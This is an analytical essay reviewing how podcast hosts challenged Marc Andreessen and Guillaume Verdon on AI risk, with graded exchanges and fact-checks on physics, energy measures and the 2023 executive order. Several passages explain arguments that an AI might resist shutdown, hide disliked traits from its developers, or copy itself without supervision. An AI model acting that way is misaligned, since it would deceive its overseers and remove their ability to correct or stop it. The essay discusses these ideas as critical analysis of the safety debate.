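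The part about evolution has some force. Aggression, fear of death and the desire for status helped our ancestors reproduce, and there is no obvious reason for a computer program to share them. People who imagine AI resenting its makers are probably projecting human feelings onto it.

But "no goals" does not follow from "not alive". A chess program is not alive and feels nothing about winning, yet it chooses moves that lead to checkmate and responds to its opponent's attempts to prevent it. In the sense that matters to the opponent, it has a goal. Developers also train AI systems towards a target. They adjust a language model's weights to reduce its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text, and can then train it further to complete tasks. This does not prove that the finished model wants anything, since a system can be trained towards a goal without pursuing that goal itself. It does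 show that whether a system pursues goals depends on how it works and what it learned, not on whether it is alive.

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the books mentioned in Fridman's episode, explains why evolution may not be necessary either. A system with almost any long-term goal will do better if it keeps running, acquires resources and stops people from changing the goal. Even without a survival instinct, it could resist being switched off because it cannot finish its task once it is off.

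Harris had made a similar argument in his TED talk seven years earlier. He feared that machines would become so much more competent than people that even a small difference between their goals and ours could be disastrous. He compared this to people destroying an ant colony that is in the way of a building. He did not expect the machines to become malevolent, so he already had an answer to the toaster comparison, which works best against fears of killer robots like those in films.

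That preparation was of limited use, because Harris's argument assumes that advanced machines will have goals and Andreessen denies this. If each man only repeats his premise, they reach a stalemate. It would be more productive to ask Andreessen what a machine would have to do before he would say that it had a goal. If he named some behaviour, developers could look for it. If he replied that no behaviour could count, his claim would be a matter of definition and would not show whether AI is safe.

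Jacobs noticed a related inconsistency and called it a bait and switch. Early in the essay, Andreessen describes AI as "infinitely compassionate" and says it will give each child a machine version of infinite love, but when he discusses danger, he says it is just code that wants nothing. Andreessen could reasonably reply that "compassionate" is shorthand for how an AI tutor behaves, not what it feels. But then safety advocates can use "goal" as the same kind of shorthand, since an AI that acts compassionately without feeling compassion could also act dangerously without feeling malice.

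A better argument for Andreessen's conclusion starts from how language models work. Bostrom wrote before they existed, and his best-known example is a machine that single-mindedly turns everything into paper clips. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and they can discuss why turning people into paper clips would be wrong. Harris's list of topics includes the current state of these models. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology, and the Future of Humanity* (Malice and Andreessen, 2026), a June 2026 interview, Andreessen was still explaining how they differ from earlier visions of AI.

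This is a serious reason to doubt the crudest stories about AI misunderstanding its instructions. It is less reassuring about AI's motives, because a con man also understands what his victims value. A model can describe human morality accurately without being guided by it, particularly if its developers later train it to succeed at something else.

### Can anyone test a prediction of catastrophe?

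Andreessen also calls predictions of AI catastrophe unscientific. He asks what hypothesis could be tested, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know the danger was getting close. He thinks safety advocates mostly reply that he can't prove a catastrophe won't happen.

These are good questions, and any host should want them answered, whatever their views. A theory that treats both good and bad behaviour by AI as signs of danger would deserve his criticism. Also, nobody can run the decisive experiment on human extinction.

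However, the argument for catastrophe is made up of smaller claims, several of which researchers can test, such as whether a model deceives its testers, tries to avoid being shut down, or could operate without human help. Some of this work began before Andreessen wrote. OpenAI let an outside non-profit, the Alignment Research Center, examine GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, and the testers found the model ineffective at copying itself and gathering resources on its own. That result supports Andreessen's confidence about the models of the time. It also partly answers his third question, because a model that succeeded at these tasks would be a sign that the danger was getting closer.

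His own forecasts would do no better by the standard he sets. He does not explain what would falsify the claim that AI will save the world, or how people would know if it had stopped being true. Most claims about the distant future have this problem, so it is not much of a criticism of him, but it does mean that he can't dismiss only the pessimistic ones as unscientific. When neither side can run the decisive experiment, people have to compare how bad it would be for each side to be wrong. Delaying AI might delay cures for diseases, a real harm that he rightly emphasises, but a society can recover from a delay and not from extinction.

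Andreessen infers from past panics about electric lighting, cars and radio that people are probably panicking now about AI, and he recommends the Pessimists Archive, a collection of past alarms about technology. Jacobs asked whether anyone has ever correctly predicted harm from a new technology, and where those people appear in the archive. The question is fair, because a collection of foolish warnings cannot show what proportion of all warnings were foolish. Andreessen acknowledges in his essay that many technologies have had bad outcomes.

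Andreessen also told Fridman that scientists who make moral judgements about technology have a "catastrophically bad" track record, according to TwinMind's *Marc Andreessen*, a machine-written summary of the episode. He added that policies to prevent AI risks would do "extraordinary damage", and raised the possibility of military strikes on data centres.

Even if scientists are poor moral judges, many warnings about AI are technical predictions about what machines will do, and the people who build the machines have relevant knowledge of that. The argument would also count against researchers who think AI is safe, and it gives no reason to trust investors more.

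The remark about military strikes refers to Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in TIME. He proposed an international ban on large training runs and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a data centre that broke it. Andreessen was entitled to object that such a policy could start a war. But Jacobs considered Yudkowsky about as extreme as critics of AI get, and complained that the essay treats his proposals as typical. Many safety advocates wanted much less, such as independent testing before release. Asking Andreessen which of these milder measures he would accept, and why not the others, would have tested his position better than another argument about air strikes.

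### Dwarkesh Patel's written reply

Dwarkesh Patel was well placed to answer the essay because he had already interviewed Andreessen. He had asked him whether NFTs (tradable digital certificates of ownership) are useless, whether he should be funding flying cars instead, and where his firm was most vulnerable. The writer Byrne Hobart praised Patel for asking questions that other interviewers don't. Patel replied to the essay in writing, in *Contra Marc Andreessen on AI*, where he could quote each claim and respond without interruption.

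Andreessen first argues that AI is safe partly because people build, own and control it. Patel replied that the scientists who built Chernobyl did not want a meltdown, and that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a pandemic. The second example is weak because nobody has established that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Chernobyl is enough to make the point, since people designed the reactor, owned it and were operating it when it exploded.

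Chernobyl shows that owning a machine does not guarantee control over it, but it offers little evidence about how likely an AI catastrophe is. The Soviet authorities eventually contained the damage, and a reactor does not anticipate its operators' attempts to shut it down. If anything, a machine that could plan would be harder to contain.

Patel also argued that AI could be more powerful than any human. Some readers objected that Andreessen had only predicted machines that would augment human intelligence. But Andreessen promised in his essay that AI would help to cure all diseases and achieve interstellar travel, which he said had been impossible to tackle without it. Tools that made this possible would be extraordinarily powerful, whoever used them. It is hard to maintain both that AI will transform civilisation and that it will remain easy to manage.

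One reader extended the point with an argument that doesn't depend on AI having goals. A country that controls its own nuclear weapons still cannot stop another country from using one against it. Similarly, each company or government might keep control of its own AI while competition pushed all of them towards an outcome none of them wanted. Andreessen's assurance that people will control AI does not address this, because those people may be rivals.

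The third argument is about China, which Andreessen presents as the main reason not to slow down. Patel agreed that it would be harmful if China developed advanced AI first, but he thought much of the harm would arise because Chinese developers would probably ignore alignment. If so, an American company that neglected alignment to win the race would cause much of the harm it was trying to prevent.

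One critic thought Patel had this backwards, because the Chinese government badly wants AI to follow its political line and so has more reason to work on alignment than a loosely regulated American firm does. This is plausible for chatbots that might criticise the Communist Party, but censoring a chatbot may not teach anyone how to control a system more capable than its makers. If the critic is right, China's progress is still worrying, but mainly because of what its government might do with an obedient AI.

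Other readers thought Patel had missed the point about the category error. They described AI as computer programs that run statistical models, and argued that imagining a dangerous program does not show that anyone could build one. One of them compared regulating AI to regulating lasers in case somebody makes one that burns through the Earth's core. That comparison assumes, without showing it, that dangerous AI is as far-fetched as such a laser. No serious engineer was trying to build that laser, whereas several leading AI companies had openly set out to build machines that could do most of what people can.

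Andreessen does not appear to have published a reply to Patel's arguments. He has continued to give interviews about AI, and by 2026 he was putting more weight on a different objection. a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026) is an April conversation about advances in reasoning, self-improvement and coding agents (programs that carry out software tasks over many steps). According to its description, he thinks utopians and doomers are both "too optimistic about the pace of change", because a world of eight billion people is messy and slow to adapt.

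This claim is more plausible than the one about toasters, and many earlier technologies did take decades to spread. But in 2023 he had expected progress to speed up very quickly "if we let it". A slow pace would also give people more time to deal with dangerous AI, but it would not show that there is no danger. It is also awkward to keep insisting that AI can't have goals while celebrating agents that developers value because they keep working until a task is done.

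## Guillaume Verdon with Lex Fridman, December 2023: which objections were pressed

Fridman spent about half an hour on the dangers of AI with Andreessen in June 2023, and longer with Verdon that December. The Lex Fridman Podcast published a full transcript of the Verdon interview, so readers can follow each objection until Fridman dropped it. Verdon mentions that Extropic announced its funding "last week", which dates the recording to about the second week of December, shortly after Forbes had named him.

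### How Fridman framed the interview and used the time

Fridman introduced Verdon warmly. He said the conversation would explore the "intellectual foundation" beneath e/acc's jokes, and he called the Forbes piece "a doxxing article". At the end he thanked Verdon for his work, humour and wisdom. But he presented the opposing view fairly, as caution about an unpredictable technology, and explained that "doomers" and "decels" were e/acc's names for its opponents.

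Fridman questioned the word "doxxing" during the conversation. He probably recorded his introduction afterwards, since it refers to things the two men discussed, and adopted Verdon's word there. Fortune was more guarded, putting "doxing" in quotation marks in its report on the episode, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023).

Going by the transcript's chapter headings, the main discussion of power and AI danger runs for 37 minutes, from 0:36 to 1:13, or a little over a fifth of the episode. The next 32 minutes cover quantum computing, aliens and black holes. Fridman spent 18 minutes on the Forbes article, anonymity and bots, about nine on Extropic's hardware, and another 18 near the end on Verdon's working day, his two identities, his advice to young people, death and the meaning of life.

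Much of this suited Verdon, a physicist who had only just begun to speak under his own name. It also means that Fridman had time to ask more about the dangers of AI. His hardest run of questions lasted four minutes, about 2 percent of the episode.

### A concession about bots

Verdon defended anonymity partly because he thought a society adapts better when people can voice unpopular ideas. Fridman asked whether the same protection would let someone run an army of anonymous accounts written by language models. Verdon joked that e/acc had started in a basement, then argued that language models should have free speech too, because they would eventually have good advice about how to steer civilisation.

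Fridman objected again, comparing the bots to the sheep in *Animal Farm* and pointing out that swarms of them would threaten the variety of thought that Verdon wanted to protect. Verdon agreed and suggested that platforms should certify human users, who could still use pseudonyms, and clearly identify bots. He had defended free speech for machines two and a half minutes earlier, but now accepted a rule that treats them differently from people.

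This exchange rates a 3 on the challenge scale. Fridman got Verdon to make one of the clearest concessions in the interview by holding him to a value he already professed.

### Four recommendations from AI researchers

Fridman next asked whether there was room for deliberate caution as well as growth. Verdon gave his usual argument for relying on liability and the market instead of heavy regulation.

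Fridman then turned to *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023), which two dozen researchers had published that October. The paper warns that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems that pursue goals on their own. Fridman read out four of its recommendations and asked whether Verdon agreed with any. This was a good approach because someone who opposes "heavy-handed" rules may still accept lighter ones, and the answers would show which rules Verdon accepts.

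| What Fridman read out | What Bengio and colleagues propose | Verdon's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent auditors should have access to AI laboratories | Regulators should be able to test advanced systems for dangerous capabilities before release | Auditing firms will appear anyway, because customers will want proof of reliability |
| Governments and companies should spend a third of their AI research funding on safety | At least a third should go to safety and ethical use | The figure is arbitrary, and organisations will spend what they need to compete |
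| Companies must adopt safety measures if they find dangerous capabilities | Companies should promptly publish detailed "if-then" commitments, to cover the period before regulation arrives | None |
| Companies should be liable for foreseeable and preventable harm | The law should hold developers and owners of the most advanced models accountable | He had already said that whoever deploys a system should be liable |

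Verdon had a point about the spending share, since Bengio and colleagues do not explain why they chose a third. They would not leave the amount to the market because companies in a race are tempted to save money on safety, and because making models more capable will probably not solve some of the problems, such as models that learn to exploit weaknesses in testing.

His answer about auditors missed the purpose of the proposal. Customers want to know whether a product works for them, but Bengio and colleagues want somebody to check whether a model can copy itself, break into computers or help people make pandemic pathogens. A model could reliably do everything its customers ask and still fail that test.

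Verdon's position on liability differed from the paper's more than it sounded. He would hold the deployer responsible, while the paper names developers and owners. The difference matters for open-source AI, which Verdon champions. If somebody downloads a model and causes harm with it, the company that released it might not have to pay under his rule.

Liability also deters less when the possible damage is far greater than any company could pay for. An article in Noema explains that a company in that position has no financial reason to care whether the potential harm grows further, and proposes punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have become catastrophes. Fridman treated liability as common ground and did not ask about any of this.

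Verdon skipped if-then commitments, the recommendation that was hardest for him to answer. Customers may want the capability that makes a model dangerous, as a criminal would want a model that is good at hacking, so demand for reliable products gives a company no reason to hold that capability back. An if-then commitment would give it one. But Fridman had read out all four recommendations together and asked about "any of that", which let Verdon choose which to answer. Verdon moved on to his fear of a government-backed AI cartel and called for a "separation of AI and state". Fridman took up that topic and never returned to the list.

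Fridman had also left out the measures Verdon would have liked least. An IBTimes UK report summarised the paper's proposals in wording very close to Fridman's, but included a fifth, a licensing system for cutting-edge models. Bengio and colleagues also want governments to be ready to pause development if worrying capabilities appear. Fridman's selection probably made the paper sound more compatible with e/acc than it is. The exchange earns a 2 because Fridman put a rival position to Verdon once and accepted a partial answer.

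Fridman was more persistent about monopoly. He asked what would happen if one company made a big leap and kept its methods secret. Verdon doubted that any company could pull away so fast, and said that open-source models close behind the leaders would prevent it. Fridman replied that nobody knows what building artificial general intelligence (AGI) will take, and that nuclear weapons show how technical barriers can keep small players out. "That's what we're trying to avoid," Verdon said, a significant retreat from predicting that there would be no monopoly to merely hoping to prevent one. He then talked about the concentrated supply chain for AI chips and his own plans to build alternatives. This exchange earns a 3.

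### Natural selection, dogs and the market

The hardest questioning begins just before 0:54. Verdon had said that whatever arrangement of matter grows fastest will prevail, and that people can either join the acceleration or give up technology and go back to the forest. Fridman responded by citing the work of Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher Verdon had backed out of debating.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks argues that natural selection operates outside biology too, wherever things differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some versions spread more because of their traits. AI systems meet all three conditions because companies build many different ones, base new ones on old ones, and copy whatever performs best.

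Hendrycks then considers which traits will spread. If one company instructs its AI never to break the law and another instructs its AI only to avoid getting caught, the second AI has more options, so it will generally do better and competitors will imitate it. Competition also pushes companies to remove human checks that slow them down. He expects the most successful systems to be "selfish", meaning that they behave in ways that help them spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to. AI generations could also follow each other far faster than animal generations, which would speed up the process.

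Fridman compressed Hendrycks's argument into a few sentences, but Verdon could not easily dismiss it, because Hendrycks shares much of e/acc's picture of the world. Hendrycks cites Fisher's theorem about variety and adaptation, which Verdon and Bayeslord use to defend competition. He agrees with them that AI is evolving through competition, but concludes that this could end in human extinction.

Verdon answered that the market is already selecting AIs that are useful to people, much as people turned wolves into dogs. He expected this to produce "highly aligned AI". He added that humans working with AI are a powerful combination, and that AI alone would not clearly displace that combination.

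Boudry and Friederich defend the comparison with dogs in *The Selfish Machine?*, replying to Hendrycks that evolution produces very different results when intelligent beings do the selecting. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems are domesticated by that test too, since developers decide which models to build, release and abandon.

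Boudry and Friederich also set limits that Verdon did not mention. They warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe", because breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army might select AIs for lethality. If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they could "go feral", in which case Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks's fears would be justified. They conclude that people must always keep control over which systems get copied, which is awkward for a movement that wants every hacker and student to have powerful models.

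Hendrycks also anticipated the comparison, and argues in an appendix that people choosing among AIs can rarely choose the safest because they have to keep up with their competitors. If one company selects against selfish traits, another can still build a more selfish and more successful system. An AI that understands how people are selecting it may also learn to hide the traits they dislike, which wolves could not do. Boudry and Friederich find this last point partly circular, since an AI would already need to be somewhat selfish to want to deceive its breeders. They accept that deceptive AI might be dangerous for other reasons.

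Given these arguments, Verdon's comparison is plausible only while people control the copying and care about the right traits. His other point is weaker. Hendrycks grants that mixed teams of humans and AIs may do best at first, but he compares their later prospects to those of a jury of adults and toddlers.

Fridman accepted that people are creating the selection pressure "right now", but worried that they cannot foresee everything the process will produce and that AI could do damage on a very large scale. Verdon cut in with "The scale of the upside", and Fridman said yes. Verdon then described two possible futures, one in which people augment themselves with AI and settle other planets, and one in which they never create the technology and lose all its benefits. He felt responsible to the future people who could live in the larger civilisation.

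This did not answer the question, because a large potential benefit doesn't make unforeseen damage less likely, and can even be a reason to go slowly. Hendrycks points out that, for people who think on a cosmic scale, each year of delay would lose at most a few colonised galaxies, which is trivial compared with the risk of ruining the entire future through haste.

Fridman asked whether there was a middle ground between the two options Verdon had offered, a complete stop and "all systems go", and whether there was any argument for caution. Verdon repeated that the market would be cautious, because nobody puts money into things that have "negative utility to them". When Fridman objected that markets are often misinformed or dishonest, Verdon said this was why people need freedom of information, speech and thought.

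Free speech helps with poor information and some kinds of manipulation. It does much less about harm to people outside the transaction, whom Verdon's phrase "to them" leaves out. Bengio and colleagues compare AI companies to manufacturers that release waste into rivers to cut costs. Even if everybody knows about the pollution, customers may still buy the cheaper product because they live elsewhere. Fridman had been reading from their paper a quarter of an hour earlier, but he moved on to p(doom) without raising the comparison.

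Fridman pressed Verdon with four challenges in four minutes. Each differed slightly from the last, which kept the conversation moving but let Verdon leave each answer incomplete. The exchange about Hendrycks and unintended consequences scores 3 because Fridman pressed him again after the answer about dogs. The exchange about markets still scores 2, as it did when the scale was introduced.

Verdon gave a more moderate answer to the middle-ground question almost an hour later, when Fridman was no longer challenging him. He mentioned that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had created "d/acc", a variant of e/acc that seeks a middle way between e/acc and AI safety. Verdon said that the best balance between centralisation and decentralisation is always in the middle, and that e/acc pushes hard in one direction because he thought the debate had tilted too far in the other.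 If that is his real view, he accepts a case for caution and thinks other people are already making it. Fridman did not connect this answer with his earlier question.

### The probability of doom and the AI dictator

Verdon argued that the future is too chaotic for anyone to estimate p(doom), and that anyone who could forecast that well would be rich from trading shares. He also argued that people evolved to dwell on frightening futures. Fridman conceded this bias but maintained that a rough judgement was possible.

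Verdon then named the concentration of AI in very few hands as one of the biggest existential risks, and considered it much more likely than scenarios based on films like *The Terminator*. He may be right, and he had historical evidence that people abuse concentrated power. But ranking the two catastrophes by likelihood was inconsistent with his claim that the future is too chaotic for estimates. He also said that he asks AI safety advocates to lay out each step towards disaster with a probability attached, although he had just called such calculations sloppy. Fridman did not mention either inconsistency.

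Fridman raised a more useful objection when he applied Verdon's own fear of centralised power to AI, asking whether an AGI could become the dictator. He suggested that people might hand over decisions because the machine allocates resources better, and that it might eventually conclude that humans are dispensable. He recalled Jonathan Swift's satirical proposal to feed poor children to the rich, in which the arithmetic works but the value of human life is ignored.

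Verdon replied that a single intelligence trying to monitor and control everything would be inefficient, just as a company would be if all 10,000 employees reported directly to the chief executive, even if that executive were an AI. Nature and business have both ended up with layers of local control, and he expects the same of AI. This is a reasonable argument against central planning, but a dictator can stay in power without being efficient. Stalin, whom Fridman had mentioned, ran a wasteful economy and ruled until he died.

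Fridman asked whether competition would therefore continue at the very top, then found the weak point in Verdon's argument. He said he hoped AGI would not fail in ways that human organisations cannot, because Verdon was "describing human systems mostly". Verdon said "Right," and Fridman moved on to a much easier point without waiting for more. He hoped that a rival would emerge if one company gained a monopoly on AGI, and Verdon listed OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral to show that rivals do appear.

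By this point Fridman had raised both sides of the central disagreement but had not connected them. Verdon relies on competition among many AIs to prevent tyranny, while Hendrycks thinks that this competition will make them dangerous, even without a dictator. It would have been more useful for Verdon to explain why competing AIs would restrain one another and still leave people in charge than to list more companies.

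Both exchanges earn a 3. The second is a borderline case because Fridman phrased his best objection as a hope.

### Gentler questions in the second half

After the long discussion of physics, Fridman challenged Verdon less often. He asked whether e/acc was to some degree a cult, explaining that attractive ideas can lead people to stop thinking independently. Verdon replied that the movement was playful, and that its members call thermodynamics their god and "sometimes we do cult-like things", but have no ceremonies or robes. More seriously, he argued that cults punish people who leave or start rivals, whereas he encourages variants. Buterin's d/acc supports that claim. Groupthink can exist even when nobody forbids dissent, but Fridman moved on to humour instead of pressing this point, so the exchange scores a 2.

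Fridman also asked about Elon Musk, whom Verdon celebrates even though Musk has long warned that AI could threaten humanity. Verdon admitted that this was "somewhat" contradictory, but he attributed the contradiction to Musk, who opposes much regulation but supports it for AI. Fridman then softened the objection by comparing fear of AI to a deadline that helps him work.

Verdon also said he would support AI safety if nobody else were working on it, but that safety is "the perfect cover" for centralising power, since no amount of control makes people completely safe. Fridman agreed that history offers some bad examples. This exchange scores 0. Verdon's claim needed a challenge, because a motive for misusing safety rules does not show that a particular rule is unnecessary.

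When Verdon defended billionaires as people who have proved that they allocate capital well, Fridman asked why criticism of them is so popular. The question invited Verdon to explain his critics' psychology, and he attributed their criticism to a "victim mindset". Mollman's Fortune story about this passage left out the arguments about AI risk but quoted a dissenter, the columnist Ezra Klein, who had warned that contempt for society turns people against growth.

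Fridman's last sustained challenge came after two and a half hours. Verdon had argued that effective altruists can be led astray because they measure progress by how people feel, while e/acc uses energy, an objective measure. Fridman distrusted any attempt to reduce human experience to a formula and asked whether people should be wary of "the tyranny of an equation". Verdon answered that the physics is only statistical, but that people can't opt out of thermodynamics any more than they can opt out of gravity.

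That reply changed the subject from what people should value to what they cannot avoid. Everyone is subject to gravity, but that doesn't make falling a good measure of success. Fridman then made a different point, that people fill gaps in their knowledge with stories and use a story about doing good to get others to do harm. But he applied this to "all movements", so Verdon could agree without conceding anything about e/acc in particular. Verdon said that e/acc invites scepticism.

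Fridman tried once more, asking what had gone wrong with effective altruism that might also go wrong with e/acc. Verdon said effective altruists had gained money and influence, which sometimes corrupt people. He did not name a way e/acc might fail, saying only that it assumes everyone acts out of self-interest and relies on competition to keep them in check. Fridman then asked what a perfectly productive day looks like. The whole exchange scores a 3.

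### How the grades fall

Fourteen exchanges about e/acc, AI or Verdon's wider philosophy were substantial enough to grade.

| Grade | Number | Exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | Physics favours a better future; safety as a cover for centralised power |
| 1 | 2 | The self-aware "techno-capital" machine; billionaires |
| 2 | 4 | The four recommendations; cautious markets; whether e/acc is a cult; Musk's warnings |
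| 3 | 6 | Anonymous bots; monopoly; Hendrycks and unintended consequences; p(doom); AGI as a dictator; the "tyranny of an equation" |

Fridman objected at least once in ten of the fourteen arguments, more than a listener might expect from his warm introduction and closing thanks. The count somewhat overstates how much he challenged Verdon, because it covers only arguments the two men discussed and leaves out factual claims Verdon made in passing. A stricter reader might also lower the grade for the exchange about the AI dictator to a 2. Five of the six highest grades came in the first 73 minutes, and one in the remaining 99.

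## Guillaume Verdon with Lex Fridman, December 2023: factual claims that passed unquestioned

Fridman objected to most of Verdon's arguments about AI, but he seldom checked the facts behind them. Verdon made several factual claims in the middle of longer answers, and Fridman did not ask where they came from. The claims range from statistical physics to the wording of a federal order, so few hosts could have corrected all of them on the spot. The times below come from the Lex Fridman Podcast's transcript.

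| Time | What Verdon said | What Fridman did next |
|---|---|---|
| 0:15 | The laws of physics say the future will be "better and grander statistically" | Turned to the Forbes article |
| 0:37 | The market will select AIs that are "more reliable, more safe" and aligned | Read out four safety recommendations, and questioned markets in general 20 minutes later |
| 2:10 | Under a US executive order, "everybody needs to register their GPU" | Asked how much AI safety matters to e/acc |
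| 2:13 | AI safety advocates have proposed "a global panopticon" | Agreed that history offers bad examples |
| 2:30 | Energy is a measure of progress "that cannot be gamed" | Asked about reducing human life to an equation |
| 2:33 | Effective altruists are "literally controlling the board of OpenAI" | Asked about Verdon's perfect working day |

### Do the laws of physics promise a better future?

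Verdon takes his physics from Jeremy England. At 0:10, Verdon said that arrangements of matter that capture usable energy and give off more heat are "exponentially more likely". Shortly afterwards, he called himself a proponent of England's theory of how life emerged.

England's result is about why some processes don't run backwards. Molecules obey laws of motion that work equally well in both directions, so any process could in principle reverse. But if the process released heat, the reversal needs that heat to flow back in at just the right moments, and this becomes exponentially less likely the more heat there was. England (2013), in *Statistical physics of self-replication*, applied this to large-scale changes such as one bacterium becoming two, and derived an inequality:

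β⟨Q⟩ + ln[π(II→I) / π(I→II)] + ΔS ≥ 0

In the case of the bacterium, the terms have these meanings:

- I is a flask of nutrients containing one bacterium that is about to divide, and II is the same flask with two.
- π(I→II) is the probability that one bacterium becomes two in a given time. π(II→I) is the probability of the reverse, in which one of the two cells turns back into food.
- ⟨Q⟩ is the average heat that the flask releases into its surroundings. β is one divided by the temperature, measured in units of energy, so β⟨Q⟩ is a plain number.
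- ΔS is the change in entropy inside the flask. Entropy is roughly a measure of how many microscopic arrangements fit the same overall description.

Two cells almost never turn back into one, so the logarithm is a large negative number that the other terms must offset. If division is a million times more likely than its reversal, and we ignore the change in entropy, the flask must release at least 13.8 units of heat, because the natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8.

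The numbers for a real cell are far larger. An *E. coli* bacterium contains about 1.6 billion peptide bonds, the links that hold proteins together. A bond would typically take about 600 years to break by itself, while the cell divides in about 20 minutes. England estimated from these figures that division must release at least 42 units of heat per bond. The measured amount is 220, less than six times the minimum. The estimate is rough. England's draft from the previous year, *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication* (2012), put the ratio below three, and it rose when he changed how he modelled the cell's disintegration.

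This result supports much less than Verdon needs. It sets a minimum on the heat a cell releases, but gives no reason for a cell above that minimum to release as much as possible. "Exponentially more likely" here also compares a process only with its own reversal, not with other things that might happen instead. A library fire releases a great deal of heat and will never reverse, but that does not make the library more likely to burn than to remain standing.

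England did connect heat with growth. For a simple population in which each member copies itself at a rate g and breaks down into its ingredients at a rate δ, he found that the heat and entropy from making one copy must add up to at least ln(g/δ). So if two replicators are otherwise alike, the one that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. Ruelle (2015), in *Biology and nonequilibrium*, rederived England's general relation by a different route and considered its physical basis serious.

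But Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no universal link of this kind can exist. He holds that the laws of thermodynamics do not allow a replicator both to multiply and to decay back into its original ingredients at fixed rates per individual. It may decay into waste products instead, but that is a separate process, so the heat from copying does not limit its rate. Kolchinsky objects to the link with growth rates, not to the general inequality.

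Verdon could instead rely on dissipative adaptation, a hypothesis England developed later, which does compare rival outcomes. When an outside source such as sunlight drives a collection of matter, the relative odds of two arrangements depend on how much energy each stores, how easily the matter can move into and out of each, and how much work the matter absorbed on the way. If the first two factors are equal, matter should tend towards arrangements with a history of absorbing and dissipating energy well. This is closer to what Verdon said, but those two factors are rarely equal, and nobody has shown that the hypothesis describes economies or civilisations.

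England's own comments also count against a confident forecast. He thought thermodynamics might allow *E. coli* to grow dramatically faster while giving off the same heat, though the speed of its internal machinery probably limits it much more tightly. He also calculated that fragility can be an advantage. RNA breaks down in water in about four years and DNA in about 30 million, so in a simple copying reaction that takes an hour, DNA would have to release at least 16 kilocalories per mole, compared with 7 for RNA. The reaction supplies about 10, so only RNA can copy itself this way. The process therefore sometimes favours what is simpler and less durable, and does not always lead to something grander.

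England also stressed that an observer, not physics, decides which arrangements of atoms count as copies. The observer could classify the same atoms in many other ways. Anyone who says that civilisation is growing has similarly chosen what to count, and if machines count, civilisation could grow even after all humans have died.

Later in the interview (0:59:40), Verdon made the more defensible claim that systems suited to growth and replication will become more common. This is close to ordinary natural selection and does not depend on how much heat the systems release. It somewhat supports "grander" but not "better", since a virus that spreads well also becomes more common.

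He came closest to answering this objection at 1:49:43, when he said that adaptation based on thermodynamics had produced humanity, that the process "is good and we should keep it going", and that this was e/acc's core thesis. He was adding a value judgement to the physics, not deriving one from it. He had also said that people have a responsibility to extend the process because it brought them here. But famine and disease also shaped human evolution, and nobody has a duty to keep them going.

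### Can anyone game a measure based on energy?

Verdon rejected good feelings as a measure of progress because people could maximise them by stimulating their brains directly or scrolling through TikTok forever. He argued that energy is objective and "cannot be gamed", but later in the same sentence he said only that there are "not many ways to game it".

Verdon had a point about units. A joule is the same amount of energy today as it was in 1900, while economists who compare national incomes over time have to adjust for changing prices. But a reliable unit does not make energy use a good measure of progress, because anyone can game the measure by wasting energy.

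Verdon had given a good example himself an hour earlier, when he said he would not run ordinary machine learning on a quantum computer because it would be like sending a package across a city by rocket when a delivery truck would do (1:21:08). The rocket uses far more energy to deliver the same package, so it would score higher on his measure.

In Bitcoin, for example, computers compete to add blocks of transactions to a ledger, and the software regularly adjusts the difficulty so that a new block appears about every ten minutes. If everybody doubles their electricity use, the network produces no more blocks than before. It does become more expensive to attack, so the extra energy is not entirely wasted, but the benefit is much smaller than the doubling would suggest.

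Efficiency causes the opposite problem. Replacing an old light bulb with an LED gives the same light for a fraction of the electricity, but the measure falls. Americans use less energy per person than they did in the early 1970s, though economic output per person has more than doubled. Even England admired his bacterium for how little heat it wastes. MIT News' *How quickly can a bacterium grow* describes it as replicating almost as efficiently as possible.

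Verdon did not discuss waste in the interview, but other things he said suggest two replies. He thinks competition moves resources to whatever uses them productively, so a company that wasted energy would soon lose to its rivals. This is often true, but it makes prices and profits the test of which uses of energy are worthwhile, and he had wanted a measure that did not depend on money.

The better reply is that Verdon was thinking on a far larger scale. The Kardashev scale, which e/acc wants humanity to climb, ranks civilisations by the energy they use. The first milestone, as Verdon defined it, equals all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or nearly 9,000 times what people use now. Waste alone could not raise energy use that far. Over such a range, energy use probably does indicate what a civilisation can do. But it doesn't measure whether anyone is better off, and it is too coarse to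 help decide how quickly to release the next AI model.

### What the executive order required

Verdon told Fridman that the US government's executive order treated open-source language models as "dual-use technologies" that the government should control. He also said that everybody would have to register their GPUs (the chips used for AI) and their "big matrices", by which he presumably meant their models' weights.

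The order, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, did contain something like this. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. It also required some developers and owners of computers to send reports to the government, and it applied to individuals as well as companies. But the text published by GovInfo, the government's document service, set very high thresholds until the Commerce Department could write its own:

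- **Models.** A company had to report on a model if training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The reports covered its training plans, who held the weights, how the company protected them and how the model performed in safety tests.
- **Computing clusters.** An owner had to report a cluster's location and total computing power if its machines were in one data centre, had very fast connections and could together perform 10^20 operations per second.

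Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip at the time, can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision then common for training, so reaching the threshold of 10^20 would take about 100,000 chips. Counting the chip's faster, less precise operations would halve that to about 50,000. At roughly $30,000 each, 100,000 chips would have cost about $3 billion. Verdon said he had started out in a basement with "about 100K of GPUs" (0:29:06). If he meant dollars, enough chips to reach the threshold would have cost about 30,000 times as much.

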